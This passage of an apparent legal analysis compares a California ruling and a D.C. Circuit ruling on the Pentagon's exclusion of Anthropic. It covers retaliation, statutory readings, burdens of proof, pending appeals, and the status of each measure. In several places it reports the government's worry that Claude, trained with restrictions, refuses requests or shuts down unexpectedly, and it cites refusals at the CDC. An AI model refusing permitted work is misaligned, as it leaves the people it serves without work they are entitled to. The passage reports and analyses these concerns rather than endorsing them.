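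Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". That could happen without anyone at Anthropic being disloyal. AFPI similarly wrote of "operational uncertainty" when it criticized Judge Lin's August ruling.

The fear that Claude had been trained to refuse some requests is much more believable than the fear of sabotage, but it does not fit the contract dispute very well. Deleting the two limits from the contract would not have changed Claude's training, so the worry would have remained after Amodei signed. Yet Hegseth had offered to keep Claude if he signed. The majority's best answer is probably that a company willing to lose a contract over its principles is more likely to train those principles into its next model.

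Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* (2026) reprinted the main passage on retaliation. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but found no causal link between the two. Anthropic had argued for restrictions since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. Officials acted only when the talks broke down over the contract term.

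The majority quoted some of the insults in Hegseth's post but gave them little weight, because such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging what the executive does. It pointed instead to his complaints about a supplier holding a veto, and concluded, "The nub of this dispute was contractual".

This timeline is strong evidence against Anthropic's broad theory that officials punished it for its views on AI, but weak evidence against the narrower theory that they punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon in February. Officials had tolerated the company's general advocacy for years, but that does not show how they would react when its chief executive told the country that their demands made no sense.

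The timeline also does not mention Amodei's interview of 12 February or discuss the complaints about the press in Michael's memo, although Anthropic had quoted the complaints in its brief. A reader who saw only Hegseth's post could reasonably think the contract was the main grievance, but that is harder to believe after reading an official risk assessment that lists publicity among its reasons.

Henderson concluded that section 4713 did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the First Amendment claim, and the vote on retaliation was two to none. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of Anthropic, she thought the company did meet the statute's definition of a risk, but this must be a slip, since that view would have put her in the majority.

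The reprinted passage does not mention Amodei and Michael's emails, and it is unclear whether the judges had all of them. Anthropic filed its 422-page appendix on 22 April, ten weeks before the emails appeared on the California docket. But the Pentagon may have included the emails in its section 4713 record, and the "very close" email had been public since March.

The emails would have helped both sides in the Washington case. Michael was still asking for the clause in February, after the January essay, as one would expect from the majority's account. But his email of 4 March suggests the talks had not broken down in the way the majority described.

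### Differences that come from the cases themselves

A judge could accept both Judge Lin's reading of section 3252 and the majority's reading of section 4713 without contradiction. A developer that openly trains a model to refuse orders is hard to call a covert adversary under section 3252, but it comes closer to being "any person" who may "manipulate" a system under section 4713, the newer statute. The wording still leaves room for disagreement, since Henderson thought the exclusion went beyond even section 4713.

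The scope of the measures probably mattered more to the question of motive. Judge Lin also had to consider Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings. Neither is easy to explain as protecting military systems, so both made her more inclined to see punishment. Katsas and Rao had to decide only whether the Pentagon could exclude one supplier from its own purchases and subcontracts. On its own, that exclusion looks much more like a customer changing suppliers than punishment.

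The two courts also had different records. Judge Lin had Anthropic's undisputed evidence about how Claude works. In Washington, Anthropic apparently filed a second petition against the Pentagon's June decision to uphold the exclusion, and the court combined it with the first on 24 June. The majority was therefore reviewing a decision that Anthropic had already had a chance to contest inside the department.

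This helps explain why the courts disagreed about the right to a hearing. Judge Lin said the hearing had to come before the punishment because the government had shown no emergency. The majority was satisfied that the Pentagon had "promptly notified" Anthropic and listened to it afterwards. Section 4713 allows the government to act before hearing from the company in urgent cases, but the Constitution may require more than a statute does, and the majority's position is not easy to reconcile with its own court's decision in *Hesai*. On 19 August, the day after that decision, Anthropic sent the judges a new authority, very likely *Hesai*.

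The rest of the difference comes from the two courts considering different predictions by the Pentagon. One court deferred to the prediction that an AI model may refuse a request, which an official can make with very little evidence because models often do. Judge Lin refused to defer to the prediction that an American company with security clearances would secretly damage its own product, which requires much more evidence. She said she would have ruled the same way under the most deferential standard, so the courts' willingness to defer doesn't by itself explain the opposite results.

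### Disagreement about the facts

The courts described the same two episodes differently. Katsas wrote that restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion", while Judge Lin discussed only the refusals at the CDC. The section 4713 record may have contained other examples, but if it did not, the majority was judging a military model by the behavior of a civilian one.

Katsas also described a dispute about whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Judge Lin saw only one executive's question, which Amodei's undisputed assurance had answered. The majority relied on this episode to conclude that officials had become unsure of Claude. Such doubt would be justified if an objection had gone unanswered during a war, but much less so if the chief executive had already cleared up the question.

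The courts' most important factual disagreement was over Amodei's public statement of 26 February, which the majority called a refusal to accept a contract term and Judge Lin called criticism of the government's position. It was both, and each court's description led almost automatically to its finding on motive. Neither court heard Hegseth or Michael testify, so neither could ask which part of the statement had angered them.

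### Disagreement about the law

The courts applied different burdens of proof, so they might have split even if they had agreed on every fact. Under Judge Lin's approach, the burden shifted to the government once Anthropic showed that its speech was a substantial factor in the government's decision. The D.C. Circuit majority required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion, found no link, and so never reached the government's burden. If Hegseth was angry about both the refusal and the publicity, as seems likely, Anthropic can win under Judge Lin's approach but has a much harder task under the majority's.

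The courts also disagreed about how much to rely on political insults. Judge Lin read the posts closely for evidence of motive. The majority thought judges should rarely rely on such language. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view in the government employees case, but Hegseth put his insults in the announcement of the penalty itself.

The courts also disagreed about how much of the bargaining counts as speech. Judge Lin protected even Anthropic's private explanations of its limits. The majority protected Anthropic's advocacy but treated its refusal to agree as a separate matter that the Pentagon could act on. The majority's distinction is easier to apply to ordinary government contracts, but a supplier can hardly refuse a term on principle without saying why.

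Politics may have influenced the results. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Joe Biden appointed Judge Lin. But Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, also voted for Anthropic, on a question of statutory interpretation with no obvious political side.

The majority's opinion is most persuasive on the question before it. A department that distrusts the restrictions trained into a model has a plausible reason to remove it, even if the majority gave too little attention to the evidence in the memo. The majority did not consider the order to every agency or the ban on commercial dealings, so its opinion gives no direct reason to doubt Judge Lin's finding that those were retaliation.

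### Appeals, and what still binds Anthropic

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's central complaint, that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Judge Lin's.

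The last point is weaker than it sounds, because an appeals court has no duty to follow a trial judge elsewhere in the country. The complaint about unchecked power is stronger, because if a supplier can count as a risk without intending harm, section 4713 could apply to almost any company whose product has limits its customer dislikes.

The rehearing petition was still undecided on 20 November. Morse predicted a rehearing based on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. That is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but Henderson's dissent and the breadth of the majority's reading make this case a better candidate than most. Anthropic does not need to go to the Supreme Court yet, because a timely rehearing petition postpones the deadline. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, so the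 parties had not settled by then.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling in California. It had 60 days to do so. The permanent injunction has probably made the government's paused appeal against the March order pointless. An appeal against the August ruling would let the Ninth Circuit decide whether Judge Lin was right to settle motive without a trial, and how far its own decision in the government employees case protects the Pentagon.

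The latest rulings leave the four measures as follows.

| Measure | Latest ruling |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to every federal agency | Permanent injunction against agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Cancelled |
| Section 3252 designation | Cancelled |
| Section 4713 exclusion | Upheld and in force |

The last row matters most for the Pentagon's own work. The section 4713 exclusion covers information technology in general, so it keeps Claude out of national security systems even though Judge Lin cancelled the designation specific to those systems. It also blocks contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts, as MeriTalk reported in April. Anthropic's victory in California matters more outside the Pentagon. Civilian agencies may buy Claude again, and defense contractors may use it in their other business.
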